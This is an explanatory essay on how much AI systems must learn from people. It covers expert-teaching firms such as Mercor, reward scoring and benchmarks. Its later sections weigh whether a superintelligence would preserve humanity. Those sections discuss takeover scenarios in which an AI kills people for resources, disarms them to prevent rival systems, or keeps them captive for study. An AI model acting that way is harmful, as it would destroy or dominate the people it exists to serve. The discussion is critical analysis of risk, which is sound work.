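The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. Running that many real experiments one after another, at a day each, would take about 79,000 years. An AGI would need far fewer attempts and could run many at once. But it would still have to wait for crops to ripen, and it couldn't copy a patient to repeat an experiment a million times.

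Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug would still need trials that take time, even if AI had helped design it. Suppose 50% of patients recover with the old treatment and 60% with the new one. A trial would need nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A clever design might reduce that number. But finding out whether patients are still well after five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the answer.

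Someone who remembers an earlier trial can save part of this effort. The chemist could mention her failed reaction, and a nurse might know that patients secretly stopped taking their tablets because they tasted foul.

An AGI can learn by asking people only when someone knows the answer. Nobody can describe the long-term effects of a drug that no one has taken. An AGI working on entirely new drugs might therefore learn less from people than one running an ordinary hospital, where the staff have already seen most of what goes wrong.

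Other experiments would be wrong to carry out, however fast. A system should not starve a village to learn how people share food in a famine, but it can ask people who survived one or read any memoirs they wrote. A simulation would be a poor substitute for either, because its designers would first have to know how hungry people behave.

No experiment can repeat a past event. If four people met without taking minutes, a system has to ask them what they agreed on or look for evidence in what they did afterwards.

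Even when an AGI could learn something by experiment, the people affected may prefer that it ask them. A household robot could find the spare keys by opening every drawer, but the family would probably rather tell it where the keys are.

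## What AI developers pay people to teach

When a model does a job badly, its developer can let it practise or pay someone who does the job well to teach it. By 2026 developers were paying lawyers, dermatologists, poets and air traffic controllers to do this. They would be wasting their money if a model trained on the public record had nothing left to learn from such people, so this spending is evidence that present models still lack something, though it is less clear how much of that is knowledge.

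Many of these experts work through companies that recruit them and sell their work to developers. One of the largest is Mercor, in San Francisco, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment business.

### From a task to a training score

An expert starts by writing a realistic task. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, whose team at Mercor writes assignments about fictional cases. In one assignment, a model must write the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan. The file contains school records, a medical report and notes from interviews with the pupil and a parent.

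The expert then writes a model answer and a marking scheme, which lists what a good answer must contain. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project on which several hundred people did this for questions that users might ask a chatbot. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked it. Experts also judge the AI's own attempts. They write medical cases and legal questions hard enough to make the AI fail, then correct its answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

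Developers need marking schemes because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good. In a hypothetical legal example, a client wants to know how much notice it must give to leave an office lease early. The lease requires six months, but an amendment in another file changed this to nine. The lawyer who sets the task awards 5 points for saying nine months, 2 for citing the amendment, 2 for giving the last date for notice and 1 for plain language, and the total becomes the answer's training score. An answer that cites anything invented scores zero. One legal benchmark has a similar rule, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

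The model makes four attempts, and a second model marks them against the scheme:

| Attempt | Score out of 1 | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Says six months, in plain language | 0.1 | −0.375 |
| Says nine, cites the amendment, plain language, no date | 0.8 | +0.325 |
| Meets every criterion | 1.0 | +0.525 |
| Says nine, but cites an invented court case | 0 | −0.475 |

The average score is 0.475. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to $r_j - \bar{r}$, where $r_j$ is the attempt's score and $\bar{r}$ is the average.

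The rule that an amendment overrides a lease had probably appeared many times in the model's earlier training data. Training on this score teaches the model to look for an amendment. Developers are therefore paying partly for a way to tell good work from bad, which a model can need even when it has all the relevant facts.

The scheme, like a software test, misses whatever its writer forgot to include, such as a rule that the client must have paid all its rent before it can leave. If all four attempts had given six months as the answer and scored 0.1, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. In that case, the developer could still train the model to imitate the lawyer's own answer.

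Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that, according to a Mercor spokeswoman, the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise the AI's work. A developer that buys such a criticism pays for human teaching but receives another model's output.

### The size of the market

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced on 10 November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Investors had valued it at about $10 billion in October 2025 (CNA, 2026). According to NDTV, Foody also claimed $250 million in gross sales in the latest month and $3 billion in "gross annualised revenue", which is that month's sales multiplied by twelve.

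Gross revenue normally includes the money a company passes on to its contractors. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), The Star's reprint of an August New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That is roughly three-quarters of the $2 billion annual revenue rate Mercor passed in June and half the rate it claimed in November, though its payments had probably risen by then too.

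Foody's announcement also mentions more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but most of them can't be doing much paid work at any one time. At Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 250,000 hours of work a week, the equivalent of 6,300 full-time jobs.

Advertised rates vary widely. The highest in this table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, and from CBS News's *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*.

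| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry expert | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Doctor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, general range | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist who checks search results | $50 | CBS News |
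| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |

Some people earn far less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a Finnish report about a company that offered Swedish speakers €26 an hour or more to label data, but workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

These rates reflect what the professions pay more than gaps in the models. A doctor who trains models for Mercor told Fast Company that the work pays about the same per hour as medicine. Developers have to match what he could earn at a hospital, however much or little he teaches the model.

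### Work from past jobs

Developers have also sought work that professionals did for someone else. Liberal.gr, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company, asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. In a presentation, OpenAI reportedly asked for the actual file, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, instead of a summary. It told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that a laboratory doing this takes a big risk because it has to trust contractors to judge what is confidential.

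A consultant who uploads an old slide deck teaches the system something if she also describes the problem the deck was meant to solve. Without that description, uploading the deck is no more teaching than scanning a library book is. The description may matter more once she has removed the client's name and figures, because her advice may have depended on those details.

### Turning jobs into tests

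In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tried to measure how well models do this kind of work in 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and professionals. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

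In the first results, experts judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a score of 70.9% from December 2025, and Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by April 2026.

More recent results compare models with each other. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, but its lead over Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) was well within the margin of error. These ratings don't show how the models compare with a professional. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it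 than GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 84.9% doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of a job, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. They also put all the context into the request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out context that a new employee would ask a colleague about.

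Some of the models' failures had little to do with expertise. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its files and formatting, without teaching it anything about fields such as accounting, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

Models do much worse on a newer test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. In its finance tasks, models have to find the facts about a company takeover in some 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of all the tasks and that every model scored zero in law.

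The contrast with 84.9% is smaller than it looks, because passing a task and matching a professional's work are different standards. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores, and the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data, which benefit if models appear to need more of it. Still, the results suggest that models do much worse at a job when nobody has gathered the facts for them. If the difficulty is keeping track of 2,000 files, more teaching from lawyers might not fix it.

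### Will demand for experts last?

Foody says demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He has a financial interest in selling that knowledge, but Mercor's growth gives his claim some support. Its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion around February 2026, $2 billion in June and $3 billion by November, while models were improving quickly. Those figures look more like steady growth than compounding, though Foody says growth has sped up in the past six months.

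The growth also doesn't show that each developer needs more teaching. Foody says Mercor more than doubled its number of customers in a year, to over 100, as ordinary companies began to test and train their own models. Total spending could therefore rise even if each customer needed less teaching.

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, however, struggles to write problems that models can't solve. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour. An expert paid to find a model's mistakes has less to offer when the model stops making them, and if Grechuk's corrections work, they make his next problem harder to write.

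Grechuk's account is one person's report about mathematics, where models can practise against proof checkers, and it doesn't show that human lessons caused the improvement. But it fits the pay rates, which are lowest for simple tasks that many people, and perhaps the models themselves, can do. Developers may stop needing one kind of lesson and start paying for a harder kind. Total demand for human lessons could then grow for years, even though no single lesson stays useful for long.

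Mercor sees plenty of room for growth. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, it reports that the tests it has indexed cover only 208 of 923 US occupations. Those tests don't measure how well models do the work of the other 715, and models may already be good at some of it.

Better evidence would come from training two copies of a leading model, only one of them on experts' lessons, and having other experts compare their work blind. The rise in GDPval scores can't isolate the effect of those lessons, because developers were improving their models in many other ways at the same time. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that getting a model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance can take laborious work to find or generate data. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*,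 attribute major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. Both claims could be right, since a model also needs tasks and scores to practise on, but neither he nor they measure how much the experts added.

### What a price can show

When a developer pays a lawyer $400 for an hour, it presumably expects the lesson to be worth at least that much. Even a small lesson can justify the fee, because if it improves the answers to a million later questions, it costs 0.04 cents per question. The developer could also be wrong about the lesson's value, especially if it is buying lessons because its competitors are. Investors in Ineffable Intelligence have instead bet on a company that plans to do without human data.

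The price developers pay for an hour of teaching is a poor guide to what that hour would be worth to an AGI. Ng points out that people generalise far more widely than models do, from much less text and practice. A junior lawyer who once missed an amendment would probably check for one in every later contract, while a current model may need many marked examples to learn to do so. An AGI that learned as fast as she does would need far fewer hours of teaching, even if each explanation were worth more to it. It might also write a better marking scheme than hers, and so need her only for facts about her clients that it couldn't find elsewhere.

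Market prices also leave out the teaching that people do for free. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it. A company may pay Mercor to turn its own procedures into tests, but its staff also correct the AI systems they use during their normal work. A clerk who tells a system that the Leeds office never accepts invoices on a Friday, for example, gets no extra pay for doing so.

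## Whether a superintelligence would preserve people for what they know

If a clerk in Leeds knows something that an AI system doesn't, the system may have a reason to ask her. Some writers go further and argue that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, would have a reason to keep her and everyone else alive. *AI Needs Us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues roughly as follows:

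1. People are so complex that no model of them can be perfect.
2. A system can therefore learn some facts about people only by observing them.
3. A superintelligence wants to learn as much as possible.
4. Destroying humanity would put an end to the observations.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would preserve humanity.

The argument that a superintelligence would preserve people as a source of knowledge treats them as something to study. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports the view that a system would only need to watch people, because it could observe them forever without anyone explaining anything to it.

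### Complexity and prediction

The post's case that no model of people can be perfect starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed computer, $p$ is a program that makes it output $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to go round. Fewer than one in a thousand such records has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

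*AI Needs Us?* suggests that the shortest program that reproduces a person's life might be as long as the life itself. This is probably an exaggeration, because people repeat themselves, and a system that can predict most of what someone does needs to store only the exceptions. Even if a life could not be compressed, a system could still store a detailed enough recording to cover everything the person has already done. The argument for preserving people therefore has to rest on what they will do next.

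For that, the post relies on sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. If each collision between snooker balls multiplies an error by $r$, an initial error $\delta_0$ grows after $n$ collisions to

$$\delta_n = \delta_0\, r^n.$$

Suppose $r$ is 10 and the system has measured a ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre. After six collisions its prediction could be wrong by a metre, and predicting six more would require measurements a million times finer. The post cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that by the ninth collision the prediction has to include the gravity of a person standing next to the table.

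It also suggests that human society is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run step by step. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Pi has low complexity because a short program can print its digits forever, but finding more digits still takes work.

Even a superintelligence plausibly couldn't predict everything that happens in human affairs, but it wouldn't necessarily want to find out what happened.

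### Why unpredictability is not enough

Information about what people will do would be useful to a superintelligence only if it changed a decision, so being hard to predict would not be enough reason to preserve them. A snooker ball's position after twelve collisions is also very hard to predict, but nobody keeps a table running forever to find out where the balls go.

A reader of *AI Needs Us?* made a similar objection using pi. The only way to know more of its digits is to keep computing them, so a system that wanted to learn as much as possible would build ever larger computers, and could even use the atoms in people's bodies to do so. The reader concluded that the argument proves too much because it leaves out the system's priorities.

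The post's author replied that a system must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent, so it would rather study people than pi. But a system can be good at learning about complex things without preferring them. And if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the preference wouldn't favour people. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that random noise is more complex than humans, so a system with this preference might eventually replace them with noise. Even if the measure ranked structured things above noise, a superintelligence could probably design something that scored higher than people.

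A stronger defence would specify what the knowledge is for. *AI Needs Us?* argues that a small innovation or a cultural shift could upset a system's model of the economy, and that rare events can be critical. This matters to a system that trades with people or depends on them, but a system that had got rid of people would have no human economy to predict. Much of the private information that an AGI might have to ask for is also useful only while there are people. It needs to know which lift is stuck because people use the lift, and where a patient's pain began because there is a patient to treat.

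Another reader of the post suggested that a superintelligence would study humans to predict the behaviour of civilisations it might meet in space and of the AIs they build. Humanity would be its only known example of a species that had built a superintelligence, which could make our history valuable even to a system with no interest in us. But that history would already have happened, so a system with a good record of it might not need to preserve people.

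### Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to a superintelligence's curiosity. In July 2023, while describing the plans of his AI company, xAI, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably less interesting than humanity.

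He gave a fuller version in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Elon Musk*. He argued that an AI with xAI's mission of understanding the universe would want to see where humanity goes. By eliminating people, he said, it would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and lose the information associated with humanity. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that humans don't try to increase the number of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans have at least set aside protected zones for them.

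Patel also asked why the AI wouldn't find its robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different. He accepts that people are more interesting than rocks, but says the comparison should be with everything else the AI could create. He also notes that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

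Musk called his theory a matter of probabilities and said that Grok, xAI's model, might not stick to its mission. He also plans to tell Grok to expand human consciousness, because "that's your daddy". If Grok adopted this goal, people would be safer mainly because it valued them, rather than because of its curiosity.

Curiosity also has to be about something in particular. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that being curious means preferring some truths to others, like a child who loves dinosaurs but is bored by his history homework. A developer who wants a curious AI therefore has to give it the right preferences, and *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* doubts that present training methods can do this reliably. For example, a system rewarded for exploring might become curious only about things that already exist, and nothing in its training would reveal this limit. It might then stop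 people from having children, because children would complicate matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have anything like curiosity. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that a chess program wins without feeling any drive to win, and suggest that a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated by them.

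### Samples, recordings and simulations

Even a system that wanted to understand people might not need eight billion of them. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and run simulations. A small sample works well for estimating averages. For example, a random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of humanity holds an opinion.

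Keeping only a small sample of people works badly for rare cases. If one person in a million has some unusual ability, about 8,000 such people are alive, but a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including even one. Ten thousand people also can't show how a global economy works. This is the best reply to the objection that a sample would be enough, and it fits the post's point about rare events. Still, the system could choose its sample to include unusual people, and if it needed a whole society, it might settle for one much smaller than ours.

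Recordings can't replace living people if the system later thinks of a question the recordings don't answer. A simulation might, but its designers would have to check it against real people. One reader of *AI Needs Us?* argued that a system would no longer need humans once it had calibrated its simulations, but added in a later comment that it would need real people to verify them. It would go on needing them if the simulations had to keep up with changes in real people, though this reason applies only while real people still exist.

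Sensitivity to initial conditions is a weaker reason to preserve people than the post supposes. A simulation of a woman would soon make different choices from the real woman, just as a three-week weather forecast usually gets the day's weather wrong. But the forecast can still describe realistic weather, and the simulation could still be a good example of how people behave. A superintelligence would need to preserve the woman only if its goal were to learn what she in particular would do next.

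The post also raises an ethical problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks. An accurate simulation of people might be conscious, in which case switching it off would be killing. That would deter a system that cared about the people it simulated, but such a system would presumably also care about real people and wouldn't need curiosity as a reason to spare them.

### What else it could do with the same resources

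Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that people are almost never the best means to an end. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as wheels, but the AI could rearrange the atoms in their bodies into something more symmetrical. They think the same applies to an AI that values truth, since people wouldn't be the best way to score highly on whatever measure of truth it used.

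*If Anyone Builds It* also responds to the suggestion that people would be useful for their different point of view. It argues that a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more varied than humans and take fewer resources to run. This makes it less likely that a system would need people to notice blind spots that its copies share. The system might not know how to design a mind without its own blind spots, but that gives it a reason to consult people only while it still makes mistakes that they can find.

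The best reply to all this is that keeping people would take very few resources. Their bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that their atoms would be worth less than $10^{-11}$ of what such a system values, so even a slight use for people could outweigh the gain from killing them. People also need somewhere to live, but the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The commenter adds that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so sparing people may set an AI back more through delay than through lost resources.

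Yudkowsky and Soares require too much when they say that people would have to be the best way for the AI to achieve something it wants, because keeping people takes so few resources. The AI could build its more interesting minds around other stars and leave the Earth alone. People would then only need to be worth more to it than the least valuable project it still had matter for. They may survive if the AI can run out of things that interest it more, but it will never run out of better uses for the Earth if it values every extra digit of pi as much as the last.

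A system that cared only about its own goals would keep people for their knowledge if

$$k > b + d,$$

where $k$ is the value of what it could learn from living people and from no cheaper source, $b$ is the value of the best other use of the resources they take up, and $d$ is the harm it expects them to do. The argument from complexity gives a reason to think that there will always be something left to learn from people. It gives no estimate of what that would be worth to the system. Everything therefore depends on a premise that the argument leaves out, which is that the system values this knowledge more than whatever it would gain by using the same resources differently.

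The harm people could do to a superintelligence could easily be its largest loss from keeping them alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Suppose they have a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that takes half of what the first system has. The first system's expected loss is then one part in two million of what it has, about a thousand times what it would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But it could remove most of that risk by removing people's computers, which would take away some of their freedom and leave them alive.

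A system that doesn't know what people are worth to it might keep them in case they turn out to be useful. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), an open letter to a future AI, urges it to do this because bringing humanity back would probably take a lot of resources. Turchin adds that a system that spares people can still kill them later, whereas killing them is irreversible. One reader answered the letter in the role of an AI that wants to fill the universe with squiggles. That AI would keep people until it had worked out its best strategy, and then its uncertainty would no longer protect them. Yudkowsky found the same weakness in relying on a machine's uncertainty about its goal.

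Some people who take these dangers seriously expect humanity to survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, with about half of all people dying on average. These are guesses, and people could survive for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as the AI caring about them slightly.

### How it might keep them

*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious system might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might study human happiness until it had learned enough, then move on to something else.

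Yudkowsky and Soares compare people kept for what they know to farmed chickens. Chickens survive in huge numbers because humans still have no better way to make eggs, but farmers who mainly wanted eggs put them in terrible conditions and bred them to lay faster. A system that kept people as a source of truths would likewise have reason to house them using as few resources as possible and breed the ones that suited it best.

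Musk could reply that captivity would change how people behave, so a system that wanted to see how civilisation develops would have to leave people free. This is a good reply to the comparison with chickens, because a hen still lays eggs when it is caged. But a scientist who refuses to interfere with her subjects would also refuse to help them, even by sending food during a famine, because helping would spoil the observation.
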